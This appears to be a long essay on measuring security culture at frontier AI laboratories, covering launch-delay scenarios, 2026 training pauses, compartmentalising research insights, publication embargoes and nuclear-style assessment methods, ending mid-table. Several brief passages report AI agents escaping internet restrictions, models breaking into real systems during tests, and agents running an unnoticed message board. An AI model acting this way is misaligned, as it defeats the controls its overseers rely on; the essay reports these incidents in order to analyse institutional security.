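### Scenarios with random details

Short scenarios can show how much weight people give to deadlines, cost and risk. For example, staff might read that fixing a flaw in the storage of model weights would delay a launch by 2 or 14 days and cost $50,000 or $500,000. Without the fix, a thief would have a 1% or 10% chance of copying the weights that year. Staff then say whether they would delay the launch. A computer picks each of the three values at random, so high-risk and low-risk scenarios have, on average, the same mix of delays and costs. Any consistent difference between answers to the high-risk and low-risk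 scenarios must come from the risk.

Suppose 100 employees each judge eight scenarios, giving 800 answers.

| Detail | Would delay at the lower value | Would delay at the higher value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft (1% or 10%) | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Length of delay (2 or 14 days) | 65% | 45% | −20 points |
| Cost ($50,000 or $500,000) | 58% | 52% | −6 points |

Nine extra percentage points of risk raised the share who would delay by 30 points, and 12 extra days lowered it by 20. If both effects are proportional, the exchange rate between them is:

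(30/9) ÷ (20/12) = 2

These employees would accept about two days of delay to avoid one percentage point of risk. The margin of error on each difference is about seven points if the answers are independent, so the apparent effect of cost may be due to chance.

The exchange rate is most useful for comparing groups. If senior managers would accept four days per percentage point but team leaders would accept only one, the company's stated priority is probably not reaching the people who run projects.

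Some evidence suggests that answers about such conflicts are related to real practice. In an earlier study, *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* (2004), Zohar and Luria examined supervisors of army field units, where safety could conflict with completing the mission. They used the supervisors' scripts, their usual ways of handling familiar situations, as a stand-in for behaviour. Scripts that put safety first predicted a better safety climate. The result links what leaders say they do to what their subordinates perceive, but not to accidents or thefts.

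Scenarios also state how large the risk is, so they leave out much of the real argument. People in a launch meeting are likely to disagree about whether the chance of theft is 1% or 10%, and those who want to launch have a reason to prefer the lower figure.

### What decision records show

Suppose a company grants 68 security exceptions in a year, 24 of them in the 8 weeks before launches and 44 in the other 44 weeks. That is three a week before launches and one a week otherwise, a ratio of 3. If the exceptions are independent, the margin of error puts the ratio between about 1.8 and 4.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The real uncertainty is greater, because one late project might need six exceptions for the same reason.

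Security exceptions may rise before a launch because managers relax the rules to meet the date, or because engineers change more systems. Suppose a company grants 3 exceptions a week in the 8 weeks before a launch and 1 a week otherwise. If engineers make 60 changes a week before the launch and 20 a week otherwise, 5% of changes need an exception in both periods, and the company is no more lenient before launches. Security staff may also inspect products more closely before a launch and find gaps that had existed all year, or teams may save up their requests for the launch review.

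Refusals help separate these explanations. If managers granted 24 of 30 exception requests before launches (80%) but only 44 of 88 at other times (50%), they were probably applying a lower standard under pressure. An assessor should also check whether the exceptions ended after the launch. It's best to count the pre-launch weeks back from the planned launch date, because otherwise the weeks in which a company postponed a launch for security would count as ordinary weeks.

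The reasons a company postpones launches are also good evidence of its priorities. If managers postponed five launches in a year because of faulty features and none for security, although security staff had asked for three postponements, the company fairly clearly gives security a lower priority than working features.

An assessor could also calculate the share of conflicts that managers settled in favour of security. Zohar and Luria found that a similar ratio for supervisors' decisions predicted safety climate. A company that chose security in 15 of 20 conflicts would score 75%. But if those 15 decisions each delayed work by less than a day, and choosing security in the other five would have delayed it by a week each time, its managers had chosen security only when the delay was short.

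A company that allows enough time for security when it sets a launch date will have few conflicts between security and deadlines to record. An assessor who looks only at conflicts could miss this good decision, made months before the launch.

### Shortcuts that nobody decides to take

People sometimes trade security for speed without noticing, so they leave no record of the decision. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them write code with an AI assistant. The developers tended to think about security when reviewing the assistant's code rather than while writing code themselves. At that stage, security competed with time pressure, and they applied it less consistently.

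In the observed coding sessions, no developer included security requirements in their first instructions to the assistant, even though some had just described the relevant weaknesses in the interview. More experienced developers didn't reliably do better. Some developers had devised their own precautions, such as limiting what the assistant could access, without formal guidance from their employers.

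This is a small study, and its participants weren't a sample of staff at leading AI laboratories. Bappy and colleagues deliberately didn't record where participants worked, and the coding tasks had no real launch date. Still, AI companies use coding assistants too, and a team that lets security slip in this way would never request an exception. To detect this, an assessor would have to read the instructions that staff give their assistants, or watch the staff work.

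### Pauses and staff moves

Several decisions in 2026 show what AI companies gave up when security slowed their work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company restarted it ten days later. OpenAI wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

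The pause affected ordinary researchers. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today. Earlier in August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

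OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that new requirements, including stronger evidence that models behave as intended, "slow the pace of model releases". An outsider could check this by comparing the time between releases before and after the change, though differences between the models could also affect the timing.

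The staff moves are harder to assess, since Reuters and TechRadar differ on whether a quarter of OpenAI's engineers moved to security or only set aside some time for it. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a page on automated security work, mentions a recent security sprint with more than 250 people. Even if all three accounts describe the same effort, the total staff time depends on how much of each week people spent on it. Over five weeks, 250 people would put in 1,250 working weeks if they worked full time, but only 125 if they each spent half a day a week. OpenAI also cautions that the repairs it counts as completed were not necessarily independently verified.

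Anthropic made similar decisions. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also reassigned about 150 engineers. To judge the significance of that number, an assessor would need to know what those engineers stopped doing and for how long.

Most of these measures were responses to AI models that had acted outside their limits. A company could contain its models well but protect its secrets badly against spies. Some of OpenAI's changes, such as reducing standing access rights and improving security logs, should help with both containment and spying.

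### Costly signals or public pressure

Because these pauses delay work and cost money, they are better evidence of a company's priorities than a policy document. But a pause is evidence of a strong security culture only if companies with a weak one are less likely to pause. Suppose that, in a quiet year, 30% of companies with a strong security culture and 3% of those with a weak one would pause training for two weeks to improve security. A pause would then be ten times as likely at a company with a strong culture. After a public disaster, the figures might be 95% and 80%, and a pause would be only weak evidence of a strong culture.

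OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face attack, which NDTV says had drawn scrutiny from local, state and federal officials, including the White House. Anthropic's followed its disclosure that its models had broken into real systems during tests. Almost any company in their position would have responded in some way.

OpenAI said its changes were not solely a response to the attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company also cited the growing abilities of its models, particularly Astra, which it thought might have reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. This is plausible, since OpenAI had written that threshold into its policy before the attack. But both reasons arose within a few weeks, so outsiders can't tell how OpenAI would have reacted to Astra alone.

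Both readings can be right. Public pressure may push a company into a pause, and its staff may then learn that security can delay a training run. According to Zohar's account, they would need to see this repeatedly before they believed it. The share of computing power OpenAI spends on monitoring a year later, when fewer people are watching, would be much better evidence than the announcement.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

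In February 2026, before these pauses, Anthropic weakened its stated priority. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, and dropped a promise to halt development until safeguards were ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such promises among the features these policies shared. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Two months before the rewrite, SaferAI had based Anthropic's score for tone from the top on a commitment of this kind.

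The obvious interpretation is that competition had become more important to Anthropic than caution. The new policy may also be more honest than the old one, if Anthropic's leaders had concluded that they would not stop while a rival kept going. Staff can plan around an honest policy, and they learn to discount the company's other promises when they expect it to break one.

The rewrite also shows a flaw in measuring culture by the gap between stated and enacted priorities, because a company can close the gap by promising less as well as by doing more. If Anthropic's behaviour stayed the same, the gap would have narrowed in February without any improvement in security. In August, Anthropic paused some of its training even though its promise was now weaker. Assessors should therefore record stated and enacted priorities separately and say which changed.

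### Whether competition leaves a choice

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, argued in a post quoted by NDTV that AI leaders can't give up speed for security because competition is so intense. "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure," he wrote, even against America's greatest national adversaries. On this view, well-intentioned leaders would behave much like careless ones, because whoever slowed down would fall behind. The title of PYMNTS's article on the August pause, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, reflects much the same worry. NDTV adds that security work could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public.

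One reply is that breaches cost time too, as OpenAI found in the summer. A security measure saves time overall if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where c is the time the measure takes each year, p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of a serious breach without and with it, and L is the time a breach would cost. Suppose a measure takes two weeks a year and lowers the chance of a breach from 30% to 10%. It saves time only if a breach would cost more than ten weeks. OpenAI's August training pause lasted two, though many other projects stopped for longer and the total delay isn't public.

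If only time counts, the reply works for measures that take little time and breaches that are very disruptive, but not always. It fails for a theft that nobody discovers, because it takes up none of the victim's time.

An undiscovered theft gives away the lead that the speed was meant to win. A company six months ahead of its rivals gains little from launching two weeks earlier if one of them has copied its weights. This may be the better argument for security, but it depends on who the thief is. A foreign intelligence service might never release a competing product. The damage would then fall mainly on the public, and the company's leaders would have less reason to slow down.

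Companies in the same race also don't always have similar security, though DePue's argument implies that they should. According to the US government's review of Microsoft, the company's main competitors in cloud computing had security controls that it lacked. Competition may be fiercer in AI, but the comparison suggests that a company's leaders have some freedom to decide how secure it is. Many useful measures, such as removing access that nobody uses, also take very little time away from research.

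An assessor could test the argument by adding a rival's plans to the scenarios described above. Some executives would read that a competitor is about to launch a similar model, and others that no rival is close. If 60% would delay their own launch when no rival is close but only 20% when one is, competition explains much of their reluctance to delay. If the share falls only to 55%, DePue has probably underestimated how much choice executives have, or the executives gave the answer they thought the assessor wanted.

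## Security against publication and open discussion

Taking away access that nobody uses hardly affects researchers. Stopping them from discussing an idea does more harm, because the colleagues who no longer hear about it might have improved it or found a mistake in it. Security conflicts with open discussion mostly over algorithmic insights, since researchers can use model weights without reading them but can't use a method they aren't allowed to know.

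### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep its weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, but an insight usually exists in several places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six they added include looking over someone's shoulder, a leak by a former employee, and a friendly conversation that a stranger steers towards work.

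Research has found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to keep secret. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, can be described briefly enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Knowing what doesn't work can be valuable too. A researcher who tells a friend at another company "we tried that and gave up" may save that company months of work, and probably won't feel that they have revealed anything.

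A thief can run a model at once after copying its weights, but needs chips, data and good engineers to use a stolen training method. A thief who has these can use the method in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think a company could reasonably give its weights and its insights different levels of protection.

### What each level asks of researchers

Their report sets separate levels for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that people see only what their work requires.

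| Level | What changes for researchers | Cost to their work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Better protection of accounts and devices; any employee can still read any team's work | Very small |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it; staff can report security concerns without reprisal | Small |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with lists of authorised people; no personal devices for research; spot checks of desks and devices | Noticeable |
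| ISL4 | Review of papers and social media posts; two people needed to open the most sensitive work; travel rules; searches on leaving secure areas | Large, and partly in private life |
| ISL5 | No remote work; one compartment per person for the most sensitive work; no routine sharing with foreign-national staff; possibly living on site | A different way of working altogether |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary Dr Chen, who prepares training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, the recipe's team leader gives her a summary, which is all she needs. At ISL3, she gets a similar summary through a channel that logs the transfer. At ISL5, she doesn't know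 who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and somebody hands it to her on a storage device.

The scenarios detail what an attacker could still steal at each level, but they omit how long Dr Chen waits and what happens if the summary raises a second question. They also assume that she knows what to ask for. Someone who had read the whole recipe might have noticed a problem that nobody thought to put in a summary.

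When RAND's experts argued over security measures that harm productivity, both sides mostly accepted that strong security was needed and that it would slow work down. They disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the lost productivity in a particular company. According to the report's list, only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, so the experts' estimates of what an attacker can do are probably more reliable than their estimates of how much the measures would hinder researchers.

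### What openness gives a laboratory

AI researchers brought from academia the habit of presenting unfinished work and expecting criticism. A Reuters report on OpenAI, carried by NDTV, says that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps the companies find new ideas. Openness also helps to catch errors, since colleagues from other teams have less reason to want the method to work.

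Ideas also move faster between companies that publish. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis, who heads the laboratory, says that commercial pressure now keeps some research private, which he calls a shame but understandable. He adds that slower progress may be good, because society has a lot to think through first. On that view, slower progress, one of the main drawbacks of secrecy, is partly a benefit.

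Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that researchers who value openness may be more willing to answer a spy's questions if they sound like professional interest.

A company can decide separately how openly its staff discuss research and how much it publishes. The essay series Situational Awareness describes how physicists argued, before the Second World War, for continuing research on nuclear fission but keeping the results from the Nazis. An AI company could similarly let its staff discuss nearly everything and publish very little. It would still find most of the errors that publication would help it find, but it would have to trust everyone it hired.

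### OpenAI's shared repository

According to Reuters's five sources, the wide access to code that OpenAI insiders complained about arose because the company stored most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo). Even sensitive projects were open to people who didn't work on them. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and on Slack. If this account is right, the arrangement fell short of ISL2, where restricted sharing is the default.

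OpenAI replied that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights, and that separate repositories hold much of its most sensitive work. It also said that it had limited who could access sensitive work, which one of the five sources confirmed. The reply is reassuring about the weights but less so about insights, because some of the most sensitive work may still be in the monorepo, and an outsider can't tell which methods the company classes as sensitive.

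The monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves. AI agents can now search that much code, so the company has lost this unintended protection.

In July 2025, more than a year before the Reuters report, the Financial Times described a much more closed OpenAI. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* summarises its account of "information tenting", which let only people formally "read in" to a project open or discuss it, frustrating some teams and slowing collaboration. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI also tightened its vetting of staff.

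The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI restricted access to new projects ("tenting") and left most other code where it was. Hacktron said its July 2026 break-in reached the monorepo, so the shared repository evidently still existed at least a year after the reports of tenting. How much of it Hacktron could read isn't public.

City AM reports that the clampdown intensified after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI said DeepSeek had copied its models by distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Tents would not have prevented distillation, because anyone can collect a public chatbot's answers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was already restricting who could discuss its o1 model in 2024, so DeepSeek's release can't have been the original reason for the restrictions. OpenAI said the changes were not a response to any specific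 incident.

Chat is a weak point elsewhere too. Cathedral Systems, the start-up that tested Anthropic's defences in October 2026, said it had gained access to Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts and basic account records. The access logs for those channels would show whether Cathedral read anything more.

### Publication review at Google DeepMind

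Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current DeepMind researcher telling the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

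The embargo's length is probably some evidence of its purpose. A method that would be dangerous in the wrong hands will usually still be dangerous six months later, whereas a commercial lead may have run out by then. Six months can matter a lot in a race. If better algorithms still halve the computing power needed every eight months, a company six months ahead on every method would need about 40% less computing power than its rival (1 − 2^(−6/8)), though a single paper would give away only a small part of that lead. But a government worried about a race with China might value the same delay for security reasons, so the embargo's length doesn't settle whether its purpose is commercial.

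The reasons for refusal are more telling. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* quotes researchers as saying that the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's. The first kind of paper would embarrass Google without necessarily helping a thief. The second might help attackers until OpenAI fixed the problem, which would justify a delay, but OpenAI's customers would also want to know. In Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a former researcher complained that the company now cared more about products than about publishing results for the public good.

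DeepMind replied, according to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, that researchers benefit from learning early which work they can publish, and that the laboratory still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Refusing permission early is certainly kinder than refusing it late, but the number of papers is weak evidence of openness, since a laboratory could publish hundreds while withholding the ten that mattered most.

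The stricter rules may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. An analysis by Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers work, suggests that the rules weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions (Fortune, 2026). Of those who left DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. People who moved to OpenAI after it tightened its own secrecy presumably weren't looking mainly for freedom to publish. Exit interviews could establish how many left over publication and how many over pay.

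### Training against spies

OpenAI trains its staff to watch for spies, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. In one training scenario, an employee takes their child to a San Francisco playground, where another parent, who is a spy, keeps turning up, makes friends and asks about work. Some sessions cover seduction. The company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on their laptops on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case spies have recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

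OpenAI gave this training before the arrest over the recording device, so it wasn't a reaction to that case. It also covers the casual conversations that worried RAND's experts. The San Diego phishing study is a reason not to treat attendance as success, but some of these habits are easy to observe. An assessor could count the whiteboards with readable work on them on the research floor at eight in the evening, once before the training and once three months after.

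Security training may warn staff that a friendly stranger, such as another parent at a playground, could be seeking confidential information. It is hard to check whether staff have learned this, and they could become too cautious. A researcher who suspects every friendly parent may also stop talking to academics who could have spotted a flaw in a method. Training should tell staff what they can safely discuss, including which published papers.

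### When suspicion falls on foreign staff

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's best AI talent. Mint reports that several officials in the Trump administration have called the employment of Chinese nationals a security weakness. Their worry has some basis, because a foreign government can threaten employees' relatives at home. But governments can also recruit people of any nationality with money. Prosecutors said that a former Twitter employee convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia had received hundreds of thousands of dollars.

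City AM mentions rising concern about xenophobia in an industry where many staff are of Asian descent, including many American citizens. A single arrest can make this worse. The lawyer for the Saudi engineer at OpenAI pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a law on recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Even so, a security consultant told the Journal that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no evidence for the number, and people are likely to suspect colleagues from the same country first.

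Suspicion of foreign staff can also make real spies harder to catch. Suppose five colleagues each notice an insider doing something odd, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If two of the five are foreign nationals who keep quiet for fear of drawing attention to themselves, the chance falls to about 66%. A foreign intelligence service may also approach foreign staff first, so the company particularly needs them to be able to report an approach without fearing for their jobs or visas.

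An assessor can look for unequal treatment in the security team's files. If 10% of investigations of domestic staff find a real violation but only 2% of those of foreign staff do, the team is probably opening cases against foreign staff on weaker grounds. The assessor can also compare managers' decisions on similar access requests from the two groups. Both comparisons need a fairly large number of cases, and the company should show the results only to people who can't identify individuals from them.

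### Measuring the balance

Suppose 900 of a company's 2,000 staff can open a sensitive project, or 45%. Over three months 80 of them did, and 60 of those work on it. If each person with access has a small, independent chance p of losing control of their account in a year, the chance that at least one of n people does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each account independently has a 0.1% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 59% with 900 accounts and 8% with 80. Openness helps only when people read the work, but a stolen account is dangerous even if its owner never read it. The company could therefore remove access for the 820 people who haven't read the work and lose little, although a few of them might have read it later.

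An assessor should ask the 20 readers from other teams what they were looking for and whether they found a mistake or borrowed an idea. If most did, closing the project to them would hurt the company's research. The count of people with access should include those who can get the same material through chat or an AI assistant, or the company will look more closed than it is.

A company should record when a researcher submits a draft for approval, when somebody decides, and when the paper may appear. These dates distinguish a policy, such as a six-month embargo decided on after 20 days, from six months without a decision, which is more like a refusal that nobody has to justify, especially if a conference deadline passes in the meantime. Researchers who expect a refusal may never submit a draft, so the assessor should also ask how many papers they chose not to write.

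Managers can cite security as the reason for almost any refusal to publish a paper. To test whether it was the real reason, an assessor can have an independent expert rate how much each draft would help a thief, then compare refusal rates for flattering and unflattering papers with similar ratings. Suppose reviewers refused 4 of 40 papers that made the company look good and 8 of 20 that made it look bad. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 23, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Reputation probably influenced the decisions, unless the unflattering papers were also of lower quality.

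It's better to ask staff about the last paper or project the company restricted, what reason it gave, and whether they believed it. Asking in general whether secrecy serves security or commerce will mostly collect grievances. If 40 of 50 researchers heard that the reason was security and only 15 of those believed it, the company has a problem even if the 15 are right, because people who think the rules protect profits may take them less seriously when a real secret is at stake. Authors disappointed by a restriction aren't neutral, so security staff who have seen the files should answer too.

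### What secrecy can hide

The most serious objection to restricting information is that it can conceal danger. Dangers can stay hidden inside a company even without a policy of secrecy. In July 2026, the leaders of OpenAI's incident response didn't know about the agents' message board, though colleagues had seen it. Compartmentalising information would add formal barriers to these ordinary gaps in communication.

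Staff who look for risks may be among the first to lose access. In August 2026, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department, and that critics feared the team would lose access and the ability to detect threats. Under a need-to-know rule, people outside the laboratory have a weaker claim to see its work. Google could answer the critics by showing what the team could access before and after the move.

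The public may also hear less about AI from the people who develop it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes frustration among DeepMind's London staff over limits on what they may say publicly about AI. A Bulgarian account of the same Washington Post story, *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, reports that many signed a non-disparagement clause as a condition of employment, and that dozens joined an internal discussion of it. One employee thought the clause was mainly meant to frighten people, whether or not Google could enforce it.

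Non-disparagement clauses forbid criticism even when it reveals no secrets, so they add very little to the protection that confidentiality agreements already give a company's insights. A company that wants staff to believe in its security rules would be wise to drop these clauses.

A company can often narrow access to a method and still share what it learns about safety, which is the usual reply to the objection. A warning that a model hides its mistakes from testers needn't explain how to train the model, just as Dr Chen could do her job with a summary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should publish, but from ISL2 upwards, well before the strictest compartments apply, they include protection for staff who report security concerns. A company could extend the same protection to concerns about what its models do.

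Warning other laboratories about a danger without revealing the method behind it is harder when the method itself causes the danger. If a new training technique makes models deceptive, other laboratories need to know which technique to avoid, but naming it may give away a valuable idea. The company could tell only a few named safety researchers at other laboratories, or a government institute, though this would also increase the number of people who might leak it.

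A team that summarises its own method has reasons to leave out the method's faults. A reviewer from outside the team could compare 20 summaries with the full work and count the omissions that safety staff would have wanted to know about. At ISL5 this check conflicts with the rule that nobody works across the most sensitive compartments. A company would have to exempt a few reviewers, who would then know more of its secrets than almost anyone else and be obvious targets for spies.

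## Combining the methods in one assessment

An assessor who suspects that a good survey result is misleading needs a second kind of evidence. Triangulation means checking a conclusion with several independent methods. For example, the risk management firm DNV used surveys and more than 200 interviews to assess the safety culture of Norway's rail administration in 2010 and 2011. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, reports that staff rated the organisation quite highly on reporting in both surveys. In the interviews, DNV learned that staff reported broken equipment but not their own mistakes or those of colleagues. They expected punishment and thought it was wrong to report a colleague.

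DNV also noticed that managers gave high marks to questions containing the word "safety" and lower, more varied marks to safety questions that didn't use the word. The managers attributed this to a reflex. An AI company could therefore leave the word "security" out of some of its survey statements.

When DNV asked what would cause the next big rail accident, one interviewee said it "must be something induced by nature". As DNV was finishing the first round of interviews, runaway freight wagons killed three people after a simple misunderstanding. One accident doesn't prove that the culture was at fault. But a survey would probably not have uncovered the interviewee's assumption that the next big accident would have a natural cause.

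Rolfsen, who worked for DNV, advises against assessing safety culture with a survey alone. A firm that sells interviews would benefit from that advice, but his example supports it.

### The IAEA's six stages

The IAEA divides an assessment into six stages. The last column of the table applies them to an AI laboratory of 200 people.

| Stage | What the IAEA recommends | Possible version for the laboratory |
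|---|---|---|
| 1. Commitment and team | The head of the organisation announces the assessment; people from several departments learn the method | Five people, including a researcher and an outside interviewer |
| 2. Plan | The team and senior managers agree on methods, cost and disruption | One question, eight weeks, no launch during that time |
| 3. Data collection | A survey, then interviews, with document review and observation alongside | A survey of everyone, 12 to 20 interviews, a year of records, two launch reviews |
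| 4. Analysis | The team compares its findings and looks for causes | Two days with the whole team |
| 5. Result | Red, yellow or green | One colour for each topic, with reasons |
| 6. Report and action plan | The team reports to managers, both brief the staff, and managers carry out the plan | A full report for a few people and a shorter one for everyone |

The IAEA has senior managers choose the survey topic in consultation with security staff. Managers know about recent incidents and audits, but they are unlikely to choose their own habit of overruling security staff before a launch, so an outside member of the assessment team should be able to add a topic.

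To analyse its findings, the team lists possible explanations and looks for evidence that would confirm them or rule them out. The IAEA suggests holding an early analysis session after the survey, while the team can still change the interview questions. In one of the IAEA's worked cases, many employees disagree that security is a clearly recognised value. The team's possible explanations include poor communication by managers, training that neglects security, a small security budget, and promotions that ignore security. After interviews, document review and discussions with managers, the team keeps only the explanations about communication and promotions.

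Poor communication is also one of the explanations not ruled out in the IAEA's other case, in which staff disagreed with one another about the same statement. Both cases are imaginary, but real managers will find poor communication easier to accept than a small budget, because it implies that they had the right priorities and only explained them badly. A team should write down what evidence would make it drop each explanation before it talks to managers.

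### Colours and levels

The IAEA tells teams to compare only the conclusions from different methods. Nobody knows how many complaints in interviews should offset a survey average of 5.4. The team therefore finishes analysing the results of each method, writes down what it would conclude from that method alone, and then compares the conclusions. If two of them conflict, the team goes back and checks both.

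Ideally, different people analyse each method, because someone who has just seen a favourable survey result may interpret the interviews too generously. This is difficult if the survey also has to guide the interviews, as the IAEA recommends. A team of five could tell the interviewers which survey statements divided the staff, but not whether the average answers were favourable.

The IAEA also warns that a precise score for the whole assessment could mislead. A company that scored 74 one year and 71 the next would look for a reason for the drop, although a different choice of interviewees could easily have caused it. The three colours used for the survey are enough to identify what needs attention. The final colour can differ from the survey's colour, because the other methods may have revealed something the survey missed.

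The IAEA gives numerical boundaries for the survey colours but not for the final colours, so two teams could assign different colours to the same evidence. Team members could each choose a colour privately before they discuss it, and report any disagreement.

WINS offers a scale of five levels instead, on which level 1 is the best. (RAND's security levels run the other way, so a company that uses both should refer to the WINS levels by name.)

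| Level | Name | Some typical features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | World class | All staff give security the same high priority as safety; no complacency anywhere |
| 2 | Highly effective | Most staff think security is important; frontline staff act when they find a weakness |
| 3 | Good | A senior committee oversees security; most staff are prepared to support it |
| 4 | Developing | Security means obeying the regulator's rules, which staff find intrusive |
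| 5 | Ineffective | Staff leave security to guards and the security department, and nobody takes violations seriously |

Unlike a yellow mark, the descriptions show managers what a better culture would look like. But each level combines several features that need not occur together. An AI company might have an excellent senior committee (level 3) and researchers who see security as an obstacle to their work (level 5), and WINS gives no rule for combining the two levels. Calling the company "developing" would describe neither the committee nor the researchers. That level's description of the regulator would also be wrong, since AI companies hardly have one.

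Colours are probably the better choice for an AI company's first assessments, because each topic and each group of staff can have its own colour. The WINS descriptions would still be useful in the action plan to show what to aim for.

### Indonesia's 2015 assessment

In 2015, Indonesia's National Nuclear Energy Agency (BATAN) used all four of the IAEA's methods in one assessment of a research reactor, a fuel facility and a radioactive waste facility at the same site. *Conducting Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessments in Nuclear Research Facilities* (Antariksawan, Khairul and colleagues, 2018) describes the assessment.

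The team picked 12 of the IAEA's 30 characteristics and wrote 30 survey statements, which it first tested on 25 people. The survey was answered by 277 people, about 52% of the workforce. The team also invited 45 employees to hour-long interviews, reviewed confidential documents at each facility, and had observers watch a joint training exercise from out of sight.

The overall survey average was 5.25 out of 7. Eleven characteristics were green and one, motivation, was yellow. Staff were divided over whether the organisation rewarded people for contributing to security, and most interviewees thought it had no clear system for doing so. About 18% of staff disagreed that their superior set aside time to guide them on security, and interviewees wanted more of that guidance.

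Results were almost identical across the three facilities but differed between the three groups of staff. Researchers and administrative staff, who made up 198 of the 277 respondents, gave lower scores than managers and security staff. Some of them told interviewers that security was the guards' job, and many had never received any information about it. Antariksawan and colleagues therefore recommend telling these employees more about security. That may help, but ignorance may not be the only reason for the lower scores. Researchers might also have noticed weaknesses that managers had not, or felt less obliged to give the official answer.

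The assessment's main weakness was its follow-up to the survey. The team used the interviews to explore statements that scored below average, and checked some of the high-scoring ones against documents. In Norway, the misleading answers were the favourable ones. If BATAN's staff had wrongly claimed to report their mistakes, the team might have looked up the reporting procedure, found it in order and moved on. Interviewers should ask about a few of the best results as well as the worst.

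The assessors also came mostly from BATAN's own centre for security culture, whose job includes promoting that culture. They had chosen the 12 characteristics partly because a questionnaire could assess them easily. Antariksawan and colleagues acknowledge that some interviewees seemed guarded, that observing one exercise was not enough, and that the team needed to get better at combining its results. In line with BATAN's confidentiality policy, they publish the survey averages but only a general description of the combined result, so readers can't tell whether the other three methods changed any of the colours.

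In an earlier trial in 2012 and 2013, BATAN surveyed 624 of the 1,035 employees at three research reactors and interviewed 128 (Khripunov, Kutchesfahani and Khairul, 2016, *Security Culture and its Self-Assessment as Supplementary Tools for Nuclear Security Training*). The 2015 assessment covered a different set of facilities, so comparing the two would not show whether the culture had improved.

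Khripunov and colleagues value self-assessment partly because it teaches staff about security, and they suggest holding a class beforehand to explain the indicators. The class would probably bias the survey, because the indicators describe the ideal and staff who have just learned them know which answers to give. A company that wants to run both the class and the survey should hold the class after the survey.

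### Do researchers report their mistakes?

Suppose 180 of the laboratory's 200 people are researchers, and the assessors want to know whether the researchers report their own security mistakes, such as saving unreleased code in the wrong place.

| Evidence | Finding | Conclusion from this evidence alone | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
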